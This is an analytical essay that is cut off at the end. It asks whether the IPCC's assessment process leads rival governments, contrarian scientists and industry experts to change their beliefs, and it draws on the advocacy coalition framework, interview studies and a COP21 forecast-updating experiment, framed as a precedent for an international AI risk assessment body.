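# The IPCC as a precedent for learning between opposed camps in scientific risk assessment

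## How the IPCC works and why it is seen as a place where opponents could learn

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the body through which the world's governments commission and endorse reviews of climate research. Two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), founded it in 1988. It has since published six full assessment reports, along with special reports on narrower topics. Scientists write the reports from the published literature, as the IPCC does no research of its own. Governments then agree on a short summary with the scientists.

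The people in this process disagree about a great deal. A delegate from a country that depends on oil exports, a physicist who thinks climate models exaggerate warming and an engineer employed by an energy company can all spend years reading the same evidence and arguing over the same text. Any of them might change their mind, change only what they say in public, or do neither and simply stop objecting to the wording. Knowing which of these happens is useful because people who want an international body to assess the risks of artificial intelligence often take the IPCC as their model, and part of its appeal is the hope that opponents who weigh evidence together will come to interpret it the same way.

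### A panel of governments

Governments had little direct part in the international climate assessments before the IPCC. In 1985 scientists met in Villach, Austria, at the invitation of WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation. Their conclusions about future warming drew wide attention. The three organisations then set up a small Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each nominated two members.

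The group lacked standing. Tora Skodvin, who tells this history in De Pryck and Hulme's *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2022), reports that one close observer likened its six members to private consultants to the heads of the three organisations. The US Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. American agencies also disagreed with one another about how uncertain the science was and whether it called for regulation. As a compromise, the United States recommended an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science, and WMO's Executive Council called for one in May 1987. The panel is intergovernmental in that its members are states, and the scientists who write for it are not members.

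According to De Pryck's *Why the IPCC Can't Escape Climate Politics* (2023), scientists thought the evidence strong enough for an international convention, but the United States, then the largest emitter and worried about the cost of regulation, wanted agreement on "the facts" first. It insisted on a body controlled by member states so that it could keep its hold on the issue. Skodvin is more cautious, calling control a "likely" motive, and her evidence is mostly about what the United States did. In the panel's first two years, it chaired the working group on policy responses, at a time when governments had no other forum for negotiating about them. It reportedly used the chair to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that no further action was urgent. This conduct is consistent with a wish for control, but also with quarrelling agencies having settled on a formula they could all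 accept.

Others wanted to involve governments in order to build trust. In the mid-1980s, Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chairman, had to persuade the American climate scientist Stephen Schneider that another assessment would be worth the work. Bolin told him that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part.

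The idea that the panel taught governments also goes back to its early years. Jean Ripert, who chaired the committee that negotiated the UN climate convention of 1992, credited the IPCC's intergovernmental design with "educating many government bureaucrats about the problem", which in his view made them readier to negotiate. Ripert was well placed to judge, but this is one man's recollection, and it concerns officials who knew little about climate change and learned more. A government that understood the problem well and still opposed action is a harder case. De Pryck argues that the IPCC has "never really been about convincing or educating governments", and that it gives them a place to argue over what climate change means for their economies and for collective action.

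### How a report comes about

The IPCC divides its work among three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II covers impacts, vulnerability and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which means cutting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air. Each group writes its own report, and a Synthesis Report combines them. Physical scientists dominate Working Group I, while quantitative social scientists and engineers make up most of Working Group III.

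The panel's 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report and nominate authors. They also elect the IPCC's Bureau, a board of scientists that selects the authors. The authors are volunteers who write for several years without pay from the IPCC, while their universities and institutes continue to pay their salaries.

In *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues (2024) followed Sixth Assessment Report authors for five years, attending twelve of their meetings and holding more than 200 interviews. They report that the IPCC picks authors from every region and across disciplines so that different biases meet, and that it reaches agreement by working through disagreement. Some working methods serve the same end, such as "red team/blue team" exercises, in which two groups write opposing reports. This is good evidence that argument is built into the work, but weaker evidence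 that policy opponents meet there, because a glaciologist from Chile and an economist from Norway can disagree about methods for years and agree entirely that emissions should fall. The range of authors is also limited. De Pryck notes that researchers from the Global South made up only a third of contributors to the Sixth Assessment Report.

Drafts go through three stages of review. Experts comment on the first draft. Reviewers declare their own expertise, so a scientist whom the Bureau did not select as an author can still take part. Experts and governments both review the second draft. After another revision, governments alone comment on the final draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read. Authors must consider the comments, and review editors check that they do so properly.

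The IPCC's written rules have grown from twelve points in 1991 to several dozen pages. Olivier Leclerc, who traces that growth in De Pryck and Hulme's volume, warns that the rules do not fully describe practice, since each working group also has unwritten habits that come from its members' disciplines.

Governments then endorse the report, and they do so in two quite different ways. The IPCC, in a factsheet that it revised in January 2024, defines them as follows:

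- **Approval** applies to the Summary for Policymakers. Delegates discuss the text line by line until the participating governments agree on it, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it.
- **Acceptance** applies to the full report underneath. Governments signify that it presents "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of its subject, and they do not go through it line by line.

A third procedure, adoption, applies to the Synthesis Report. Delegates discuss the report section by section but still approve its summary line by line. They approve a working group's summary in a session of that working group, which is open to all member governments. The full Panel cannot change the summary afterwards. It can only note substantial disagreements and accept the report.

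A full report runs to thousands of pages and its summary to about thirty, so governments bargain over a small fraction of what they endorse. Acceptance of the full report is almost no evidence that anyone changed their mind, because a government can accept thousands of pages that its delegates have barely opened. Approval of the summary at least shows that delegates had each sentence in front of them and let it stand, though their reasons could range from conviction to fatigue.

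### The advocacy coalition framework

The expectation that opponents might learn from each other in such a setting is based on the advocacy coalition framework. The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith began it in the 1980s, partly because they thought existing theories of policy-making neglected scientific and technical information. *Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Gabehart and Weible, 2023) describes it as an account of how coalitions form around shared belief systems and deal with allies and opponents to influence policy. Researchers still use the framework widely, and *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025) collects eleven recent case studies from around the world.

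The framework's basic unit is the policy subsystem, which consists of a topic, a territory and the people who try to influence policy on that topic there. *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Sabatier and Weible, 2007) assumes that specialists inside these subsystems do most policy-making. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) counts scientists, consultants, company staff, campaigners and journalists among these specialists. It defines a coalition as a group of them who share basic policy beliefs and coordinate their actions to a significant degree. Most subsystems contain one to five coalitions. In the IPCC, a government delegate and a chapter author may therefore belong to the same coalition, and two people writing the same chapter may belong to rival ones.

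In this theory, beliefs come in three layers. Deep core beliefs, at the bottom, are basic values, such as how much weight a person gives to individual liberty against collective protection. Policy core beliefs sit above them and concern the policy problem as a whole, for example whether governments should force emissions down. Secondary beliefs are narrower and concern particular facts and instruments, such as how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause or whether a tax works better than a technical standard.

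Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected people to give up secondary beliefs before admitting a weakness in their policy core. People cannot process everything they hear, so they filter it through their existing beliefs and tend to screen out information that threatens the deeper ones. Conflict makes this worse through what the framework's founders called the "devil shift", a tendency to exaggerate opponents' power and malice. They therefore predicted that the line-up of allies and opponents would stay much the same for a decade or so. Studies of that prediction have found stable membership in some coalitions and defections from others.

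The founders defined learning as lasting changes in thought or intended behaviour that come from experience. They thought it was much easier within a coalition than between rivals. They set out conditions for learning between rivals, three of which matter most here.

Weible and Nohrstedt describe how learning between rivals is expected to follow an upside-down U, peaking when conflict is moderate. When the stakes are low, rivals ignore each other because they have more pressing concerns. When the stakes are very high, they defend their positions and attack whatever the other side puts forward. In between, a rival's argument is threatening enough to deserve attention but not so threatening that either side stops listening. Each side also needs the technical resources to take part in the debate. Finally, the dispute must involve secondary beliefs on at least one side, rather than set the two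 sides' core beliefs directly against each other.

Rivals should learn more from each other where both accept the same kinds of quantitative data and theory. The founders added that problems in nature suit learning better than social and political ones, because controlled experiments are more feasible and the things under study do not have strategies of their own. For example, an oil exporter may change its output in response to a published forecast, but a glacier will not retreat more slowly because of one.

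A **professional forum** is prestigious enough to force professionals from rival coalitions to take part, and they argue there according to professional norms. People with shared analytical training can at least agree on what would count as a mistake, even if they want opposite policies.

These conditions are hypotheses, and the evidence for them is limited. Weible and Nohrstedt draw on a 2009 review of the framework's applications, which found that learning within coalitions tends to reinforce members' existing beliefs. The review found mixed results on whether learning between coalitions happens at all. Results on professional forums were also mixed, partly because researchers measure forums in different ways. Of the founders' five hypotheses about learning, researchers had most often tested those on conflict and forums, and had seldom tested the one on natural and social problems. One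 study found learning across coalitions at the level of the policy core, where the theory did not expect it. Weible and Nohrstedt say learning is the part of the framework that most needs work.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also described brokers, people in a subsystem who care mainly about limiting conflict and finding a reasonable solution. New information may change policy by changing the brokers' views, even if the coalitions keep theirs. An assessment could therefore have a large effect on climate policy without changing any opponent's beliefs.

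### How well the IPCC fits the conditions

The IPCC looks close to the kind of forum the theory requires. Governments have reason to attend because, as De Pryck notes, a consensus they have reached in the IPCC is hard to challenge later in the UN climate talks. This makes the account of American motives less of a problem for the theory, which requires a venue that rivals feel they must attend, even if they come to keep control. Scientific norms govern the writing and review, and the United States itself pressed for peer review at the start. Those norms have less influence on the approval session, where the working habits of diplomats and scientists mix.

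The pressure to take part does not reach everybody, however. A scientist who rejects the panel's main findings may win more attention by attacking it from outside than by drafting a paragraph within it. Critics attacked it from outside to great effect in 2009 and 2010. They used emails hacked from the University of East Anglia, a British centre of climate research, to accuse climatologists of exaggerating warming, falsely in De Pryck's account. They also found real errors in the Fourth Assessment Report, including a statement that Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035, a slip for 2350. The IPCC overhauled its procedures in response to this outside criticism, which is different from rivals learning from one another inside the panel.

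How far evidence can settle a question depends on the working group. Much of what Working Group I assesses is measurable, and its authors share a good deal of theory, although nobody can run a controlled experiment on a whole planet. Working Group III assesses economies, technologies and policies, whose outcomes depend on what people decide to do, often with the forecasts in mind. De Pryck observes that people now seldom dispute the reality of climate change, while disputes over what to do about it have grown, above all in Working Groups II and III. If she is right, the IPCC today offers the best conditions for learning on the questions that divide its participants least. The early decades, when governments and some scientists still contested the physical findings, should therefore be a better place to look for changed minds.

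The level of conflict is the hardest condition to judge because Weible and Nohrstedt give no threshold at which moderate conflict becomes high. Without one, an analyst may call a conflict moderate because learning occurred. The requirement that each side have technical resources is easier to check, and the IPCC meets it only in part. About half of the member governments regularly send representatives to the Panel's sessions, and perhaps a quarter participate actively in its work. A lone delegate from a small ministry mostly cannot contest a finding on its merits, as a large delegation with its own experts can, and so has less chance to persuade others or to learn that an objection was mistaken.

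Three groups of participants give the best chance of seeing whether opponents learn, since each includes people with reasons to resist the findings.

Delegates represent member governments in IPCC sessions. Most work in meteorological offices or in environment and climate ministries, so many probably accepted the science before they arrived. Some also contribute to their country's team at the UN climate talks, but those talks are a separate process with their own negotiators, and a delegate who learns something in an IPCC session still has to convince colleagues at home.

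Contrarian scientists have relevant credentials and publicly reject a main finding of the assessment. They have the same training and standards of evidence as the authors they dispute, so according to the theory they should be the most likely to learn. They have also staked their reputations on a position, often in front of a large audience.

Industry experts take part as authors and reviewers, and business associations attend sessions as observers. An engineer from an oil or car company may know more about a technology than anyone else on the chapter team and may fully accept the chapter's conclusions, but other people decide what the company says in public and what it lobbies for.

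## What counts as learning, and what only looks like it

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith define learning loosely, counting lasting changes in intended behaviour as well as in thought. By 1999 they had added new information as a possible cause and tied the change to policy objectives, according to *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems* (Weible, 2008), a review of how people in policy-making use science. Under either version, an official who decides to stop opposing a treaty because opposition has become expensive could count as having learned, even if their view of the climate has not changed.

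Cross-coalition learning is a lasting change of belief in members of one coalition, caused by evidence or experience shared with a rival coalition. A delegate who grows more confident after reading an ally's briefing has learned only within her coalition, but one who accepts a higher estimate of sea-level rise after weeks of argument with opponents has learned across coalitions, even if she still opposes a carbon tax. The new belief need not be true, and it may belong to any of the framework's three layers, though according to the theory, narrow, factual beliefs are the most likely to change.

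The definition also does not require policy to change. *Policy learning*, an encyclopedia entry by Hemerijck and Bokhorst (2025), does require this, since its political actors update their beliefs "and change policy accordingly". That requirement suits the study of governments that reform themselves, but it would exclude a delegate who changed her mind in an IPCC session and then lost the argument at home.

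Weible distinguishes learning from two other uses of expertise. In instrumental use, research directly shapes a decision. In political use, decision-makers cite research to justify what they have already decided, sometimes selecting or distorting it. Learning is slower than either, because findings pile up "like sedimentation" and a single report rarely changes anyone's beliefs much. Instrumental use can be mistaken for learning because it is the easiest to observe and to trace to a source. But an official may take an emissions target straight from an IPCC table because the law requires it, without any opinion on whether the table is right.

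Weible expects political use to peak in adversarial settings, where rival coalitions share few beliefs and compete for control. He expects learning between rivals mainly in collaborative settings, where they still disagree but negotiate in forums that work by consensus. The IPCC has features of both, because its governments work by consensus but many of them also face each other in the UN climate talks, which Rietig classes as adversarial in *‘Neutral’ experts?* (2014).

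### What can be mistaken for learning

An actor may change its public position because the old one now harms its interests. For example, an energy ministry might dispute an IPCC estimate for years, then drop its objection when a trading partner makes a deal conditional on climate cooperation. If its officials still doubt the estimate in private, only the ministry's public position has changed.

Circumstances can also change beliefs without evidence playing a part. Campa and Szucs (2026), in *Facing the Hard Truth*, compared American coal-mining counties where miners were laid off with those where they were not. The share of people who believed in climate change rose more in the counties with layoffs. Manufacturing layoffs did not have the same effect, and Campa and Szucs found no comparable shift on unrelated policy issues. They conclude that people whose living came from coal had resisted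 the belief to protect their self-image. The change of mind may well have been sincere, but on this account it came from a change in what people had at stake, so it was not learning from a rival.

The IPCC's own procedure most often creates a false appearance of learning when governments consent to the wording of a text. In October 2018 governments met in Incheon, South Korea, to approve the summary of a special report on global warming of 1.5°C. They discussed it line by line, through the last night, and finished on 6 October, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018). The United States let the summary pass but then told the closing session that its approval did not amount to endorsing the key findings, because governments had not negotiated the full report, according to the advocacy group Third World Network. That December, at the UN climate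 conference in Poland, the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the report. The State Department told CNN (2018) that the country would "note" the report, but welcoming it "would denote endorsement".

Few governments explain their consent so openly, and a government that approves a summary and says nothing more may have the same reservations. The American statement is not good evidence of disbelief either, because it gave an official position, and some members of the delegation may have accepted every finding.

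A country can also reverse its position without anyone changing their mind, because different people come to speak for it. Governments had asked for the 1.5°C report in 2015, while negotiating the Paris Agreement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, complained that the four objecting states had requested it themselves. By 2018 the United States had a new president. The Anchorage Daily News' *Trump administration resists global climate efforts at home and overseas* (2018) describes his administration's promotion of coal power and oil exploration. Two weeks before the dispute in Poland, the administration's own experts had published a major report warning of severe environmental harm. Both views existed within the American government, and the people in charge decided which one it took to the conference.

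In that case, replacing people made a government more resistant, but it can as easily make an institution look as if it has been persuaded. Suppose two of a ministry's ten officials accept a finding. Four sceptics retire, and four people who already accept it take their places. The share who accept it rises from 20 to 60 per cent, although no official has learned anything.

Political use of evidence can pass for learning because the user sounds well informed and cites the right reports. Rietig interviewed representatives of 26 countries, mostly at the UN climate talks, between 2009 and 2013. She concludes that the IPCC's consensus had led them to agree on the need to cut emissions and adapt, but that they interpreted its findings in line with their conflicting objectives. Most developing countries held that industrialised countries had a historical responsibility to act. Industrialised countries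 replied that developing countries would be the major emitters of this century and must accept binding cuts too. Emissions figures can support either claim, depending on whether they cover the past or the future. Her conclusion about shared beliefs is plausible, but she did not set out to measure learning, and the interviews cannot show what the representatives thought before the IPCC's findings reached them.

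Disputes over uncertainty are harder to classify. According to Scientific American, the United States and other countries objected to 66 elements of the draft summary for the 1.5°C report, and the United States urged the authors to play up uncertainties. A scientist could make the same request in good faith. The test is whether whoever makes the request would have taken a different position if the evidence had come out differently. A ministry that cites a wide range of estimates as a reason for delay, and would cite a narrow range for the same purpose, is not basing its view on the range.

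Finally, the IPCC itself learns, in the sense that it changes its procedures. In *Learning*, a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's volume, Beck and Siebenhüner distinguish adaptive learning, in which an organisation adjusts its procedures but keeps its aims, from reflexive learning, in which it rethinks its aims and basic assumptions, such as who counts as an expert. They find that the IPCC has substantially revised its procedures at least three times, in 1993, 1999 and 2010, and that its revisions have nearly always been adaptive.

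They treat the 1999 revision of the IPCC's rules as an exception. Some American scientists had accused Second Assessment Report authors of evading the review rules and falsifying results for political reasons, and the IPCC responded by turning informal scientific practice into formal rules. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an alliance of national science academies, called for fundamental changes to the IPCC's process and management, but governments settled for the adjustments they could all accept. Better rules may well make it easier for opponents to learn from each other later, but an organisation can rewrite its entire review procedure without its critics or authors changing their views about the climate.

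### Measuring how far a belief moved

Three numbers are enough for a simple measure of belief change: what a person believed before seeing a forecast (the prior), the forecast itself, and what the person says afterwards. The formula is:

stated belief = w × forecast + (1 − w) × prior

The weight, w, is how far a person moves towards the forecast, as a fraction of the gap between the forecast and their original estimate. It is 0 for someone who ignores the forecast and 1 for someone who adopts it. Suppose a delegate thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that warming will pass 2°C by a certain year. She reads an assessment that puts the chance at 80 per cent, and later gives her own estimate as 50 per cent. Then 50 = 80w + 40(1 − w), so 10 = 40w and w = 0.25, which means she has moved a quarter of the way to the forecast. Researchers asked negotiators questions of this kind around the Paris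 conference of 2015.

The measure works badly when the prior is close to the forecast. If the delegate had started at 78, a one-point slip in her final answer would change w by 0.5. A negative w means she moved away from the forecast.

A low w may be reasonable rather than stubborn. Two estimates with independent errors are best combined by weighting each in proportion to its precision, the inverse of its variance. Someone who thinks the forecast's error variance is three times that of her own estimate should use w = 1/(1 + 3), which is the delegate's 0.25. She may distrust the forecast's source, perhaps suspecting that its authors share a bias or that governments have altered the text. Or she may have private information, such as emission cuts that several large countries have agreed on but not announced.

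The delegate may also have seen much of the evidence already, in which case the forecast should change her view less. Ikefuji, Magnus and Vasnev (2023) examined the evidence on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and found that the data hold much less information than one might think, because they are correlated. From the data and the IPCC's published conclusions, they also inferred the prior beliefs of the IPCC's scientists, and they judged the prior in the Fifth Assessment Report too low. These priors affected the forecast that the delegate now has to weigh.

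Researchers can partly separate distrust from refusal by asking about several forecasts from the same source. If the delegate gives all of them little weight, she probably distrusts the source. If she discounts only those that threaten her government's policy, motivated reasoning becomes more likely, though she could still have private information on those subjects. A high w does not prove that she learned, because the formula uses her stated belief, and a person who answers 80 just to please the interviewer also gets a w of 1.

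### A case where learning weakens the will to act

*Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness to act* (Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2025) shows why growing support for climate action can be a misleading sign of learning about climate change. The paper appeared in *Energy Economics* in 2026 as *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action*.

Their subject is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report of 2013 gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the Sixth, in 2021, narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C. Freeman and colleagues measure willingness to act by how much a policymaker would pay to prevent all future climate damage. Under their assumptions this rises with the expected value of sensitivity squared:

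E[T²] = (mean of T)² + variance of T

A policymaker's willingness to act rises with expected warming. It also rises with uncertainty, because a wide range includes the most damaging outcomes. A policymaker who simply adopts the IPCC's range therefore becomes less willing to act after the 2021 report, which hardly raised the mean but sharply reduced the variance.

But most readers already have a view. The paper gives the example of a policymaker who expects a sensitivity of 2°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C, then reads one of the reports and updates correctly by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The values of E[T²] below are calculated from the paper's parameters.

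| Policymaker | Expected sensitivity (°C) | E[T²] |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the 2013 range | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| Adopts the 2021 range | 3.3 | 11.5 |
| Has a low prior and has read neither report | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Has a low prior and reads only the 2013 report | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Has a low prior and reads only the 2021 report | 3.1 | 10.1 |

The same 2021 range lowers the figure for someone who had adopted the 2013 range and raises it for the policymaker with a low prior. Her figure rises if the experts' median estimate exceeds a threshold set by her prior, about 2.8°C in this example. The 2013 median of about 2.7°C was below that threshold, and the 2021 median of about 3.2°C was above it. The experts' own uncertainty does not affect which side of the threshold a report falls on, because more certain experts pull the policymaker's mean further up but also narrow the range of outcomes she fears, and the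 two effects cancel exactly.

On the logarithmic scale the paper uses for sensitivity, the policymaker gives the 2013 report a weight of about 0.68 and the 2021 report about 0.92. The 2013 report is the awkward case because, after reading it, she expects more warming and has moved most of the way towards the experts, yet would pay slightly less to prevent that warming. An observer who looked only at her policy would conclude that she had rejected the science.

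Freeman and colleagues did not test their model on real policymakers. They assume that the reader is unbiased and that her errors are independent of the IPCC's, though independence is doubtful for anyone who has followed the same research. They cite an experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov, in which people who saw the scientific consensus became more likely to say that humans cause climate change but no more willing to donate money to combat it. Partisan bias could explain that result, and the model shows only that other explanations are possible.

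### The evidence a good study needs

A study of learning should directly ask the same people about their beliefs before and after they take part. Without the earlier answers, researchers can't distinguish a delegate whom the evidence persuaded from one who already agreed. Following the same people also keeps researchers from mistaking turnover from retirements and elections for changes of mind.

A test of learning also needs a comparison group, because a heatwave or a change of government can shift beliefs among people who never attended a meeting. In the study of coal layoffs, comparisons with manufacturing layoffs and with unrelated issues each ruled out a rival explanation. For the IPCC, a useful comparison group would be scientists whom governments nominated as authors but the Bureau did not select, though it would be imperfect because the Bureau does not choose at random. To find out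 whether working with an opponent matters, researchers would also have to compare people who study the evidence alone with people who work through it with an opponent. If both groups change their beliefs equally, the evidence was enough by itself.

People should give their answers in private, and anonymously where possible. Delegates speak for governments and company experts for employers, so a public answer may reflect instructions. Asking the same question in both settings is better still, because if only the public answer changes, that suggests a change in stated position or a bargain rather than learning.

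The last requirement is a later follow-up. A change in belief measured an hour after a presentation may fade within weeks, and the definition covers only lasting changes. Early measurement may also miss learning, because beliefs that build up gradually may show no change at first. Weible and Nohrstedt note that the framework recommends studying policy over ten years or more, which for the IPCC means more than one assessment cycle. Participants read and hear much else in that time, so researchers would have to follow the comparison group for just as long.

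## Whether government representatives changed their beliefs

Two studies have looked closely at what government representatives believe about climate change, and each meets only some of the requirements for a good test of learning. Rietig's interviews let representatives explain their views at length, but she had no record of what they had believed earlier. *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, by Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, recorded people's beliefs before and after they saw a forecast, but within a single interview. Neither study followed up with participants later.

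### Agreement on the threat, conflict over who should act

Rietig wanted to know when government representatives find expert advice useful and what they do with it. She held 48 interviews with government representatives, 37 with civil servants, who do most of the negotiating, and 11 with politicians, who make the final decisions. She also held 46 interviews with experts outside government and observed the talks.

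Earlier research had led Rietig to expect rival blocs to use science against each other, but she found no evidence that they did. Civil servants told her that they trusted university researchers as neutral, and they used the researchers' advice to work out policy options. Politicians looked for whatever supported their aims and did not distinguish between researchers and interest groups. But all sides began from the IPCC's findings and argued about what followed from them. Rietig credits the IPCC with this shared starting point, which covered the threat of climate change and the need to limit warming but not who should cut emissions.

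The belief that the world must limit warming is part of the policy core, where the theory expects little learning between rivals. Rietig's claim that the IPCC brought rivals together on this belief is therefore a strong one, and she has less evidence for it than for her findings about experts. She relies on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports of the talks and on her own observation, which mostly capture what negotiators said in front of each other. She also cites the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 and the Cancun Agreements of 2010, in which countries first agreed to keep warming within 2°C. But a small group of states drafted the Accord, and the rest may only have consented to it.

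According to Rietig, the IPCC's 2007 report strongly influenced negotiating positions, but the two years before the Copenhagen summit were too short for the key actors to change theirs. By 2011, the 2°C limit was widely accepted. This lag of about four years fits equally well with people gradually accepting the findings as they accumulated and with reluctant governments giving way under diplomatic pressure.

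Her sample also leans towards people who had little to change in their beliefs. She spoke to representatives of nine of the EU's 27 members but only three of the 50 least developed countries, and she acknowledges a bias towards industrialised countries and the EU. European governments already wanted a treaty based on what the science required, so an EU official who accepted the IPCC's findings probably had no earlier position to abandon. Someone who thinks global warming is a hoax is also unlikely to negotiate a climate treaty. Rietig contrasts the talks with American domestic politics, where sceptics still denied the problem.

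The interviews are better evidence that a representative's change of mind makes little difference once the government has settled its position. One EU representative told her that close to the talks, positions "are fixed and cannot simply be changed", because the member states have already agreed on a common line. Experts therefore have the most influence early in the yearly cycle, before ministries decide what they want. An academic who had joined a G8 country's delegation described having to argue for the government's compromise position even when it fell short of what climate change required, so the delegation's statements did not reflect this person's own beliefs.

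### How far one forecast moved people in Paris

Bosetti and colleagues interviewed 217 people from more than 100 countries at COP21, the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. They asked each person to assume that all countries kept the pledges they had submitted to cut emissions, and to give the probability that warming by 2100, relative to pre-industrial levels, would be less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C or more than 4°C. They then showed participants a path on which global emissions stayed roughly constant for the rest of the century, and the warming that 30 climate models from the Fifth Assessment Report implied for it. Participants then gave the four probabilities again, assuming emissions followed that path.

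About 19 per cent of the policymakers adopted the forecast almost exactly and 61 per cent moved towards it. Another 18 per cent did not change their answer for any of the four temperature ranges. On average, people gave the forecast less weight than their own earlier view, so w in the updating formula was below one half.

The answers moved only slightly toward the models' forecast. The researchers treated each set of four probabilities as a point and measured the straight-line distance between points, which is 0 when two sets are identical and about 1.4 when each puts all its probability on a different range. The first answers were on average 0.41 from the forecast and the final answers 0.32, so the gap closed by a little over a fifth. People changed their answers by 0.21 on average, so much of the change did not bring them closer to the forecast.

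Part of this may be noise. Only 18 per cent of respondents gave four probabilities that added up to 100 per cent, so the researchers rescaled the rest. They report that their main findings hold when they leave out the rescaled answers.

Negotiators stayed further from the forecast than the other policymakers, although the two groups had started with similar expectations. The difference is clear in range-by-range comparisons but weaker in some measures that combine all four ranges. The researchers repeated the experiment in Rotterdam in May 2016 with European business students who had prepared for months to play countries in a mock climate negotiation. The students also started with similar expectations, but they moved closer to the forecast, and 25 per cent of them adopted it almost exactly. The paper reports 140 students where it introduces the experiment but 113 in its methods and tables.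 It also says that more than half of the policymakers were negotiators, but its table lists 104 out of 217.

*Nature Climate Change* published a corrigendum to the final version of Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) on 5 April 2017. The article's change history lists only errors in author names in two references, so the correction does not seem to affect the results.

Bosetti and colleagues offer three explanations for the policymakers' caution, one of which is confidence in their first answers. Policymakers rated this confidence at a median of 5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4 for the students. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, the more confident ones stayed further from the forecast. Negotiators stayed away from it regardless of their confidence, so something else must explain their answers.

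Another possibility is that negotiators hesitate, deliberately or without noticing, to report probabilities that conflict with their country's position. If they do, the experiment partly measured official positions, even though the interviews were face to face. However, negotiators from climate-vulnerable countries, emerging economies and the largest emitters stayed no further from the forecast than other policymakers from the same groups of countries. The gap seems to come mainly from negotiators for the remaining members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries, and it is not obvious why they would be more reluctant to contradict their government's position than Chinese or Indian negotiators.

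The last explanation is that some people answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have reported how much warming they expected, when the researchers wanted to know how much to expect if emissions followed the path on the chart. A negotiator who trusted the models completely but expected emissions to rise would give an answer far from the forecast. If this happened often, policymakers learned more from the models than their answers suggest. Students knew less about climate politics, so they would have been less likely to answer based on their own view of future emissions.

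The data cannot separate these explanations. Bosetti and colleagues also hold policymakers to a high standard, since they regard adopting the forecast as the rational response for anyone who is not a climate scientist and has no private information about the models. But people without that expertise or information can also have good reasons to give a forecast little weight.

The design of the chart made some difference. Each policymaker saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

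- a box covering the middle 90 per cent of the models' estimates, with a line at the mean
- the same box, with a dot for each model outside it
- the same box, with a dot for every model

People who saw every model were more likely to move towards the forecast, except in the range above 4°C. They found the chart no more credible than other participants did, and only slightly more informative. Seeing thirty models disagree seems to have made doubtful officials more likely to move towards the forecast, rather than giving them a reason to ignore it. The effect is modest. It was not statistically significant when the researchers measured the total distance from the forecast, and there was no effect at all among the students.

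The comparison between negotiators and others has a further weakness, because the second group is hard to define. Of the 217 respondents, 84 did not give enough information to identify a country they represented, and some of them wrote "UN" or "University". The researchers may partly have compared diplomats with academics, who would be more comfortable with a chart of model results. The forecast also came from a research team, and no one from a rival coalition argued for it, so the experiment tests how policymakers respond to evidence but shows little about what they learn from opponents.

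### Why both findings can be true

Rietig found wide agreement that warming is a threat, while Bosetti and colleagues found that policymakers barely changed their views when they saw a forecast. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of belief. Someone can accept that warming is dangerous and that emissions must fall, hold a firm personal estimate of how much warming to expect, and defend a government's view that other countries should cut first. Evidence can persuade them of the danger and the need for cuts without changing their estimate or their defense of the government's view.

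The policymakers' first answers also suggest that they knew the general picture before the interviews. They thought 2 to 3°C the most likely outcome and 3 to 4°C the next most likely, close to the estimates of 2.7 and 3.5°C circulating before the conference. They had only details left to learn from the chart, and people who follow a subject professionally may well see less reason than students to revise the details.

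Their median probability of staying below 2°C was 8 per cent. At the same conference, governments agreed to hold warming "well below 2°C". This was not dishonest, because the question assumed that countries would do only what they had pledged, while the agreement set a goal. But anyone who read the text as a record of what participants expected would have been badly misled.

Both studies' results could also arise because governments send people to climate talks who already accept the science. In that case, the agreement that Rietig found would come from selection, and the small changes in belief in Paris would be the only learning the studies detected. The IPCC may still have helped to persuade these people years earlier, when they were students or junior officials. Neither study can settle this, because neither includes a measure of its respondents' beliefs from before they took up the work.

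### Delegates in the IPCC's own sessions

Both studies sampled people around the UN climate talks, who are the wrong people for studying how the IPCC affects its participants. Negotiators at the talks may know the IPCC only through its summaries, whereas IPCC delegates sit through the session in which the authors defend each sentence of a summary and explain why a range is as wide as it is. Delegates who object get an answer from the scientist who wrote the line, which is much closer to what the theory means by learning in a professional forum.

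Researchers do not seem to have given delegates anything like the Paris test. O'Reilly and colleagues, Beck and Siebenhüner, and Skodvin have instead studied the panel's authors, procedures and origins. *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC*, written for The Conversation by a researcher who has studied the panel for 15 years, describes delegates bargaining over the wording of summaries, the outline of reports and who sits on the Bureau. Leaked diplomatic cables showed American officials manoeuvring to get their candidate elected co-chair of a working group. This is good evidence of what governments want from the IPCC, but it doesn't show whether delegates believe the wording they argue for.

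The results from Paris are only a rough guide to what a study of delegates would find. Delegates get more evidence and argument than negotiators do, which should produce more learning. But many probably accepted the science before they arrived, and they also have instructions from their governments.

### When a new government takes over

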